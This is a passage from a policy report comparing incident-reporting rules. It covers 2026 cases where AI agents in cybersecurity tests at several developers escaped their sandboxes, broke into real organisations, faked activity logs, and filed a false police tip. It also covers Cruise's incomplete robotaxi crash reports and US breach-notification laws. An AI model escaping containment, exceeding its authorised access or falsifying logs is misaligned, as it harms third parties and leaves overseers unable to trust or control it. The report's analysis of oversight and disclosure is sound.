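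More details came out in stages. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners. Hugging Face had by then published a 23-page report, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to share more. In its August report, OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. Other developers can use a finding like that, but SB 53's four-item form does not require it.

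METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, published an outside review on the same day. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it investigated the incident. Those dates exclude the warnings in May and the alert on 19 July, so the review could not show whether OpenAI acted promptly on what it knew.

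### Why California did not require a report

At a California legislative hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had already told the committee that the state knew of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure.

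Snow did not go through the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, but the event can be compared with each of them.

| What SB 53 covers | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | Nobody reported an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage) | An attack that no human directed, but with no reported harm on that scale |
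| Loss of control, causing death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but nobody reported an injury |
| Deceiving the developer to evade its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, would not say whether the event was a loss of control in the legal sense. His answer would have made no difference under SB 53, since nobody was hurt.

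It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. Mission Local, drawing on METR's findings, reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive the developer. The clause makes an exception only for tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but that test measured skill at hacking.

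California could still argue that the faked logs did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. That argument is harder to make because OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Snow also testified 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so he may have had less evidence than is now public. The state has not changed its position since. In September, a spokesperson for Snow's office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to collect reports of every cyber incident at an AI company.

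An earlier draft of the law would probably have covered the break-in. The version described in *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", even if nobody was injured, and deception of the developer, whether or not it increased catastrophic risk. The committee recorded that by September legislators had narrowed several categories to events that cause actual harm, one of many changes made in response to opponents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered the incident.

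New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of an incident, so a similar break-in in 2027 could go unreported in all three states. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, whose rules define incidents differently. This suggests that overlapping laws are more useful when their definitions differ.

Even if SB 53 had applied, it might have added little in this case. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the law's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The report would also have been confidential. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful to the state than anything it would receive under the law.

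### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after the announcement. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

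The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The models had internet access, although they had been told they had none, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had escaped from a sealed environment. In the most serious case, one of the models in Anthropic's tests reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's data. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third.

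OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to find three hidden failures within three days. In terms of the five steps from failure to fix, sharing at one company led to detection at another. A confidential report to California would not have had this effect, because Anthropic would not have seen it.

Anthropic's incidents did not meet SB 53's threshold either. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the duty to report would not have applied to it no matter how serious the harm.

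On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it as a series of unauthorised actions that Claude Mythos 5 took on the live internet, to which the testers had deliberately connected it. The organisation running a test can therefore learn of a failure before the developer does, but under SB 53 only the developer has a duty to report.

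Meta was under more pressure when it disclosed its incident. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed that a model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, it blamed a configuration error by Irregular, a contractor Anthropic had also used, and compared the event to "previously reported instances with other companies". US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter to Meta, dated the disclosure to 5 August and called the victim an undisclosed third party.

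### Three kinds of delay

A company may be slow to notice a failure, slow to warn those affected, or slow to tell everyone else. A single figure for how long it took to disclose an incident can hide where the delay occurred. The published dates let readers compare OpenAI's case with the earliest of Anthropic's three.

| | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
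| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days, from the break-in to OpenAI's alert | 1–2 days | Within a day |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | About 3–4 months | 3 days | 3 days |

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before anyone had detected the incident. A routine review of test logs could have shortened the delay by months, compared with a few days at most for a shorter reporting deadline. OpenAI's shorter figure of eight days doesn't account for the warnings its staff had seen since May.

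In October, Anthropic disclosed two episodes, one involving visa forms submitted to a live government website and the other a false tip to Philadelphia police. The July incidents harmed companies whose systems had weaknesses, but a form or tip can cause harm without a break-in, because an official may take it as genuine and act on it. Neither would fall under SB 53 unless it led to injury or catastrophic harm, since the deception clause covers lies to the developer, not to the police.

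Each delay after a false tip creates a different danger. Until the developer detects what happened, officers may act on the tip and nobody can warn them. Once the developer knows the tip is false, it alone is responsible for any delay in telling the police. After it tells them, they can drop the matter, but other developers cannot check whether their own agents have done something similar until the developer publishes what happened.

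SB 53's 15-day deadline does not directly address any of these delays, because it governs when the state learns of a critical incident, not when a police department learns that a tip was false.

### Why the companies came forward

In the simple reporting model described earlier, a company is more likely to come forward when it expects to be found out. OpenAI's chance of being found out was high because Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and was studying them with outside experts, and law enforcement knew about the attack. If OpenAI had kept quiet after 20 July, it would have been betting that none of them could trace the agents back to it.

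Discovery by the victims does not explain Anthropic's decision, because the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Only Anthropic's own review revealed the incidents, which were up to several months old. A leak was still possible, because Anthropic's staff and its contractor knew about the incidents, and the victims could have told the press once Anthropic had warned them. That happened at Meta, where people familiar with the matter spoke to a reporter before the company made its statement. Anthropic took the greater risk when it told the victims, and publishing three days later added less.

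Concern for reputation could explain all three companies' disclosures, which makes the explanation hard to test. Anthropic used its post to contrast itself with OpenAI, stressing that it had found the incidents through its own review and that its models had not exploited a new flaw to get out. A company that publishes first can make such comparisons before a journalist makes less flattering ones. But Anthropic also reported that one of its models kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. A company reporting defensively would have left out this detail, because it harms the company's reputation and few outsiders could have discovered it.

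Expected regulation may also have influenced the companies' decisions to disclose, though the evidence is weak. New York's and Illinois's laws were about to take effect, and Lindsay told the August hearing that OpenAI supported mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents. But neither law would have covered these events. A company might still disclose voluntarily to influence the next law, or to make a strict one seem unnecessary. The public record does not show whether any of the three companies had either motive in July.

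The sequence of events best supports the idea that the first disclosure set a norm. Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement prompted its review, praises OpenAI for publishing and urges other laboratories to do the same. OpenAI had already taken a smaller step. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company described a separate case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The first disclosure also made later ones easier, because a company that admits to a break-in alone may look uniquely careless. Meta, the third to admit one, pointed to the other two.

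No single explanation covers all three companies. OpenAI probably disclosed mostly because the victim had discovered the break-in, and a press leak probably explains the timing of Meta's disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that a norm, together with concern for reputation, can lead a company to reveal failures that outsiders had not found. But it is only one case, and Anthropic had supported SB 53 and had a reputation for safety to protect.

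### What stayed hidden

When KQED reported in late July, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers had disclosed no similar events. There were at least three possible explanations: nothing had happened, something had happened but nobody had looked for it, or the company had found something and not disclosed it. The second was true of Anthropic until 23 July, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a company with nothing to report.

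The number of undisclosed cases cannot be estimated from the disclosed ones. Anthropic found six runs that led to break-ins among the 141,006 it examined, or about one in 23,500. Another company's rate would depend on what its models can do, what tasks it sets them and how carefully it seals its tests. Anthropic's figure also leaves out the models its employees use in their daily work, because the review looked at cybersecurity tests. Casar (2026), a US congressman, had asked the company how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits, and he complained in a follow-up letter of 2 September that it had not answered.

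Victims are also an unreliable source. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but it is a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring and a trained security team. An ordinary business might miss the intrusion or blame it on a human criminal.

Later reporting showed that at least one more incident had been missing from the public record. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in early September to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had published its full report on the Hugging Face break-in only days earlier. Either OpenAI knew about the German case and had not told the public, or it had failed to find the case in five weeks of investigation.

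By November the California governor's office was referring to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The rise from a handful in early August may mean models were escaping more often, or more companies had started checking their logs. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how many test runs each company reviewed.

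### California's response

The state first relied on existing law. Snow told the August hearing that his office had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and was writing procedures for handling serious reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the OpenAI break-in. OpenAI's terms limit which dates and questions the outside reviewers can examine, but those terms do not bind Bonta.

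OpenAI also asked for a stricter law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* traces the request to the summer's break-ins, none of which had triggered SB 53. Goryachev, a technology blogger, dates the request to 22 August and says OpenAI proposed monitoring frontier models during training and testing, and strengthening cybersecurity throughout their development. Both proposals address weaknesses that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, but neither would lower the threshold for reporting, so OpenAI would still have no duty to tell California about an identical event.

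Newsom went further in September with an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. They were also to study how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. The order also directed agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

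Their recommendations appeared on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- expand the reporting of safety incidents;
- have the state set minimum standards for AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- require verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
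- let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful versions of itself.

These are proposals, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has not changed. Dropping the requirement of death or injury from the loss-of-control clause would probably be enough to cover another incident like the Hugging Face one. A wider definition would not have revealed Anthropic's incidents any sooner, because a company can report only what it has found. Independent testing would do more to uncover such incidents, provided the testers can search a company's logs as well as examine its models.

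## Cruise's reports to several regulators after its 2023 robotaxi crash

California's SB 53 was too narrow to cover the AI agent break-ins of 2026. The rules for driverless cars were broader in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), briefed a federal agency, two state agencies and several city departments within a day. It did not volunteer to any of them that the car had dragged her, and it left this out of the written report it had to file that day.

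Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and GM had hired. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of GM's.

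### Three regulators and a missing form

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, under its Standing General Order. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars with advanced driver assistance, which a human must still supervise. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise sets out the version in force at the time. A company had to report a crash within one calendar day of learning about it and update the report on the tenth day. If it later learned anything important, it had to file again by the middle of the following month. The written account had to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

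California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads. The DMV has a collision form with space for a full description, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars on a testing permit. The car in this crash had a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, so Cruise sent the DMV only an insurance form with no room for a description. Under Cruise's reading of the rules, a company that had moved beyond testing could give the DMV less written detail about a crash.

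The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the CPUC's jurisdiction as overlapping with the DMV's. Since 2020, the CPUC has required driverless taxi companies to send it a copy of every report required by DMV rules when they file it with the DMV. This saves companies from writing two reports, but a gap in the DMV's rules carries over to the CPUC's. If Cruise was right about the collision form, it had no DMV report to send the CPUC. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) still accused Cruise of breaking the rule, because the DMV had found that the company failed to disclose what happened.

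### What Cruise told each of them

A hit-and-run driver struck the pedestrian at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran into her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her underneath it. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineering director told colleagues in an internal chat channel that the car had moved again. The full 45-second video reached the channel at 6:28 a.m. Staff discussed the dragging at two large meetings that morning, before they briefed any regulator.

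| Recipient | What Cruise told them on 3 October | When they saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A summary without the dragging; the video failed before the car's second movement | 3 October, after the briefing |
| DMV | A summary without the dragging; the two sides dispute which video Cruise played | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
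| City transport, police and fire departments | Cruise played the full video and confirmed the movement when officials asked | 3 October |
| Reporters | The car came to a complete stop after the impact | Cruise did not show it to them |

Cruise planned to play the video at each briefing and wait for questions. According to notes from a meeting before the NHTSA call, a deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone raised it. During the call, a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video, and NHTSA's staff did not see the dragging or ask about it. Cruise's staff did not mention it. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video at 1:40 p.m. and about an hour later filed a written report that omitted the dragging.

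The DMV's staff remembered a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting recalled playing the full version, though with interruptions, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not determine which version was played. Accounts of the CPUC call also conflict. Kong (2023), the analyst who took the call, testified in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that Cruise's representative described the car as stopping immediately and did not offer her a video. The representative told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered one, and internal messages from later that month support his account.

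Cruise's staff had known about the dragging for almost 11 hours when the company filed its one-day report, so the deadline does not explain the omission. Cruise also left the dragging out of its ten-day report and stated that there were no updates. (Quinn Emanuel dates this report to 10 October, and NHTSA to 11 October.) Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the order on 3 November. It had already told the public in a blog post on 24 October, where it claimed to have "proactively shared information" with all three regulators.

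### How the regulators found out

City officials learned of the dragging on the first afternoon. The video played for them without interruption, and they asked to see it again as many as half a dozen times. One official asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had.

The California DMV learned of the movement from another government agency, which its *Order of Suspension* (2023) does not name, and asked Cruise for the full video. On 11 October, DMV staff told their counterparts at the CPUC that they were seeking a longer video than Cruise had shared. At a meeting five days later, a DMV representative accused Cruise of misleading the department, and on 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

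This is good evidence for having several recipients. When a bad connection or an incomplete summary left one agency uninformed, another agency that had seen more could inform it. In the reporting formula from the first section, this raises the chance that a company's omission is discovered. NHTSA received the video on the first day, but the DMV had the power to take Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads at once, and the suspension depended on one agency passing information to another.

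But the agencies might have found out about the dragging without comparing accounts. Forbes reported it on 6 October, citing a San Francisco politician. The CPUC had asked Cruise for video the day before, without waiting to hear from the DMV, and Cruise took the full two weeks it was allowed for its answer. The agencies also shared information through ordinary conversations that might not have happened if their staff had been busier or had not known each other.

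It also matters which regulators received the reports. Cruise's incomplete account might have stood until the Forbes article if the DMV had been the only regulator, whereas NHTSA would still have had the video on the first day if it had been the only one.

### Separate briefings, separate omissions

The same events also support the case against overlapping duties. Cruise sent different people to different briefings, and each team prepared its own talking points. Only the engineer who played the video attended all four video briefings that day. Quinn Emanuel found that two of the four employees at the meeting with city officials had never seen the full video. One of them described watching the car start moving again as a "jolt of lightning". Senior managers never brought the teams together to compare what each agency had asked, so they missed that only one set of officials had asked about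 the dragging, which was the clearest sign of trouble.

Staff also judged separately what each audience should see. Before the full video was available, a senior vice president wanted regulators to first see a clip that showed only the other driver hitting the pedestrian. Colleagues objected, partly because they did not want NHTSA to accuse them of hiding anything. Some managers hesitated to show any video to the city's transport agency because they saw it as an opponent and expected a leak, but the agency ended up with one of the fullest accounts.

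A company can also use one disclosure as an excuse to leave something out of another. In October, a Cruise lawyer drafted an explanation for employees of why the first written report had omitted the dragging. The lawyer argued that the report only had to notify NHTSA of a crash, and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video. In November, the same lawyer thought the next update could omit the dragging too, because a separate recall notice would cover it. The update and the recall notice were both for NHTSA, so this can happen even with a single regulator. But each additional filing gives a company another place where it can claim to have disclosed the missing fact.

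Cruise's lawyers played a more complicated role than the earlier evidence on legal privilege might suggest. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first federal report. The two lawyers who received his draft did know, but nobody discussed adding it. One edit changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian". The paralegal then filed the ten-day report without review. He had asked colleagues for updates on both the crash and the pedestrian, and he took an answer about the pedestrian's condition as an answer to both questions. Cruise first mentioned the movement in a report because its chief legal officer, prompted by GM, insisted on a complete account. Quinn Emanuel recommended more legal review, with a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approving every report.

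A single portal for all the agencies might not have helped. If Cruise had sent the paralegal's text to every regulator at once, they would all have received the same incomplete account and had nothing to compare it with. The video was more useful than any of the written reports because it showed officials what Cruise had not described. *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) makes a similar point, urging the CPUC to set standards for companies to hand over complete video and audio.

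### The penalties

| Authority | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Unsafe vehicles, and misrepresentation of safety information | Immediate suspension of driverless permits, October 2023 |
| CPUC | No full account for 15 days, and misleading public statements | $112,500 and extra reporting, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5m and at least two years of extra reporting, September 2024 |
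| Federal prosecutors | A false report intended to influence an investigation | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

The fines came to about $2.1m. Cruise paid the pedestrian $8m, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). The suspension probably cost far more than any of the fines, since it stopped the company's driverless business in California. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere and cut its workforce by 24%.

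Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. The final amount was $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) reported as the maximum. The CPUC's earlier ruling had also cited a public utilities law that allows up to $100,000 per offence, so the amount depended heavily on which law the commission applied. The CPUC declined San Francisco's request to gather more evidence of its own rather than rely on reports that Cruise had commissioned.

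Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show Cruise meant to mislead its regulators. The firm stressed that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video and shown it to the city. It also recorded second-hand accounts of an employee saying "we dodged a bullet" because the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

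These conclusions are hard to reconcile. The law firm was working for the companies under investigation, but Cruise also had a reason to accept the prosecutors' terms, because the agreement let it avoid a trial. The admission covers the written report to NHTSA and does not establish what each employee intended at the other briefings. The CPUC did not need to resolve the question of intent, because a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by leaving out an essential fact, whatever the motive.

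The penalties could encourage other companies to disclose more, because an omission can turn a crash that another driver started into a criminal case. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for publishing its investigation, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available, which gives companies a reason to be open once an inquiry begins. However, the DMV suspended Cruise partly because of how the car behaved, and it might have done so even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. A company that expects to lose its permit whatever it discloses has less reason to be frank.

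### What the federal crash reports can show

NHTSA publishes data from the reports it receives under the Standing General Order. Regulators can use the data to find patterns, but the data are incomplete. Two weeks after the San Francisco crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two that Cruise had reported and two that had appeared only on social media.

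Soon after the investigation, on 2 November, Cruise filed a recall of 950 driving systems. The recall included a software change that would have kept the car stationary after the October crash. NHTSA published the recall notice five days later, so other companies could check whether their own cars might have the same fault. All five steps from failure to fix took about a month here, though a crash this serious in the middle of a city was unusually easy to detect.

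Crashes in the database are hard to count because one crash can appear several times. Companies file updates, and a car's manufacturer and its operator may both have to report the same crash. Cruise reported the October crash three times. When it reviewed its older filings as part of its settlement with NHTSA, it found four more reports that lacked necessary details about its driving system, and each corrected report was at least the second version. None of the crashes in those reports caused a severe injury, but the reports show that details were missing from more than the one report Cruise wrote in a crisis.

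The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so no one can tell from the database alone whether a company's cars are becoming safer. California collects mileage separately. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that driverless passenger services in the state covered about 672,000 miles between June and August 2023 and more than two million in the three months to May 2024. If the number of crashes had doubled over that time, the crash rate would have fallen by about a third. Waymo, another robotaxi company, has combined its crash reports with its own mileage to compare its cars with human drivers. Outsiders cannot do the same for a company that keeps its mileage private. NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code.

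Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the written description of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla has often done so. Readers can then see when and where the crash happened and how badly it hurt people, but not what the car did. Engineers elsewhere in the industry can learn little from such a redacted entry, even if NHTSA's staff can read the full version.

### Tesla's late reports

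In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, some of them in a single batch. The order in force at the time generally required Tesla to report a crash within one or five days of learning of it. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Late reports distort the data even when they are accurate. Recent months look safer than they were, and a batch of old crashes can later look like a sudden rise. NHTSA could spot late reports without help from another agency, because each report gives the date of the crash. It could not use this check to find crashes that companies never report.

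Another agency might have noticed missing crashes sooner, but California's special reporting rules cover autonomous vehicles, not ordinary cars with driver assistance. For these cars, the federal order is often the only rule that requires the manufacturer to report a crash. The police may record such a crash without knowing whether the driver was using the system.

### How the rules have changed

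NHTSA relaxed its order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. For automated cars, property damage of $1,000 or less no longer requires a report by itself. For cars with driver assistance, companies no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

A five-day deadline could produce better first reports when a company is still working out what happened. It would not have solved Cruise's problem, because the company's staff knew the essential fact on the first morning and still left it out on the tenth day. The higher thresholds save companies work and remove many trivial crashes from the data, but they also make counts from before and after June 2025 harder to compare, since the new rules alone could cause a fall in reports.

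California has gone the other way. In November 2024, the CPUC replaced its quarterly totals with a separate entry for each incident, including the time, the place and the car's identification number. If a company has also reported a collision to NHTSA, it must identify the federal report, which makes it easier to match the records and remove duplicates. The decision also extends the detailed requirements to companies running trials once they provide more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter. In May 2023, more than four months before the crash, CPUC staff had proposed a fuller collision report modeled on the DMV form that Cruise later decided it did not have to file.

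California kept its own reporting rules, so its data may still include minor robotaxi collisions that no longer require a federal report. But no other regulator collects crash reports for cars with driver assistance, so when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of crashes that only led to a tow, no one else was collecting them.

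## Data breach notification laws in fifty US states

A company that loses its customers' personal data in the United States may have to follow as many as 51 notification laws for the same event, one from each state and one from the District of Columbia. By comparison, driverless taxi companies report crashes to a handful of agencies. The first notification law took effect in California in 2003, so researchers have had time to measure the effects of these laws.

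A notification law might lead companies to tell more people about breaches, reduce harm to consumers, push companies to improve their security, and help other companies learn from the failure. Most studies measure harm to consumers, usually by counting reports of identity theft. AI incident reporting depends more on companies learning from one another, the effect researchers have measured least.

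### How the laws spread

In April 2002, intruders broke into a California state data centre and gained access to state employees' personal information (Joerling, *Data Breach Notification Laws*, 2010). California's notification law took effect the next year. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) quotes a legislator who co-introduced the law and attributed its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought" and several other accidents.

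In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint said it would warn 110,000 people outside California that fraudsters might have their data. Until then, only California had a breach notification law. Eight states followed in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and by the end of 2009 the total had reached 45. Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018.

A company must follow the notification law of the state where each affected customer lives, wherever the company is based. If a shop in Oregon loses data about Californians, it must notify them under California's law. A national chain may therefore have to follow all 51 laws, while a community college may have to follow only one.

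Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) compares the laws as they stood on 1 January 2026, counting the District of Columbia as a state.

| Feature | How the 51 laws differ |
|---|---|
| Deadline for telling consumers | 30 days in 5 states, 45 days in 10, 60 days in 5; no number of days in 31 |
| Report to the attorney general or another state agency | Explicitly required in 36 |
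| Public online portal for breach notices | 21 |
| Right to sue over a failure to notify | 24 |
| Paper records covered | 9 fully, 2 in part |
| Biometric data covered | 22 explicitly, 2 in part |

The event that triggers a notice also varies by state. Connecticut requires notice when someone accesses the data without permission, Delaware when someone acquires it, and Hawaii when someone has misused it or is likely to. Many states also let a company skip the notice if it investigates and concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone.

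Exemptions reduce the overlap. Forty-two states exempt financial institutions that comply with a federal financial privacy law, and 33 exempt organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. These exemptions resemble deemed compliance, in which meeting one authority's requirement counts as meeting another's. They also keep some breaches from becoming public, because banks report to federal regulators that do not publish the notices.

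### Why the different start dates help researchers

States adopted breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare a state that has just adopted a law with one that has not. This makes it easier to separate the law's effect from everything else that changed that year.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates the method by comparing Colorado, which adopted a law in 2006, with New Mexico, which had none until 2017. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. Without the law, Colorado's rate might have risen by the same 4.5, to 97. On that assumption, the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people.

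The comparison fails if the two states were already following different trends, or if the law in one state changes what happens in the other. A national retailer that improves its security because of California's law also protects its customers in New Mexico, which narrows the difference between the states and makes a useful law look weaker than it is. Since 2018, every state has had a law, so none is left to serve as a comparison.

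Counts of known breaches can mislead for the same reason as counts of incident reports, so Romanosky and colleagues counted identity thefts instead to measure the laws' effect.

### Identity theft fell, at least at first

In their published study, Romanosky and colleagues found that a notification law reduced identity theft by about 6.1%. They used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009, compared states in six-month periods, and controlled for differences in income, unemployment, fraud and related credit laws. The estimate was 5.7% in an earlier manuscript, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. It was only 2% in a still earlier version using data up to 2007, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

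The result depends on how the researchers measure identity theft. When they used reports per 100,000 people instead of the percentage change in reports, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant.

The estimate also covers all identity theft, including thefts that began with a lost wallet or stolen post. In one survey the researchers cite, 35% of identity fraud involved information that businesses controlled. If that share is right, the laws would have had to prevent about a sixth of those cases to cut the total by 6%. Another survey traced 12% of identity thefts to companies, although most victims did not know the cause. If that share is right, the laws would have had to prevent about half of the thefts traced to companies, which is hard to believe.

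Later studies agree on the direction of the early effect but not on whether it lasted. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found a fall of about 5% when repeating the analysis for 2005 to 2010, but no significant change when extending it to 2019. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) used a different statistical model on data from 2005 to 2017 and found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft.

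The laws' effect may have faded because criminals became more sophisticated, consumers stopped responding, or companies changed their national practices when the first states acted, leaving later laws little to improve.

Researchers also disagree about when some of the laws began. Vaaler and Greenwood date Florida's law to 2014, Connecticut's and Vermont's to 2012 and Texas's to 2009. Romanosky and colleagues date all four to between 2005 and 2007. The later dates may refer to laws that replaced older ones. If the earlier dates are right, Vaaler and Greenwood counted Florida as having no law for nine years when it had one, which would make any benefit of the laws harder to detect.

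Kesari (2022) studied a narrower harm, medical identity theft, which is the use of another person's details to obtain treatment or medical goods. Using complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, he compared California with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. Medical identity theft fell significantly after California revised its law in 2016. The study provides more evidence than most on the effect of changing an existing law, but only for one state.

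### What an extra recipient adds

Kesari's 2024 study comes closest to testing the effect of additional duties. It separates the laws into individual provisions and estimates how identity theft reports changed after states adopted each one. Kesari compared each state with a weighted average of states that had not yet adopted the provision, choosing the weights so that the average matched the state's reports before adoption, and then measured how far the two diverged afterward.

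| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Right to sue | −3.4% |
| Encrypted data covered | −11.5% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

Two of these provisions require that another body, either a state regulator or a credit agency, also be told of the breach, and identity theft fell after states adopted each of them. This supports the argument for telling more than one body. A regulator can investigate the breach and seek compensation for victims, and a credit agency can help them block new accounts. Both also know more about fraud than the average consumer. Kesari cannot tell which of these mechanisms was responsible for the fall.

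The percentages cannot be added together, because states may have changed other parts of their laws at the same time, and the figure for one provision may include the effects of another. The simulated states matched the real ones less well for deadlines than for any other provision, so the deadline figure is the least reliable. Identity theft reports are also an imperfect measure, because 25 state attorneys general and consumer agencies send complaints directly to the FTC's database while others do not.

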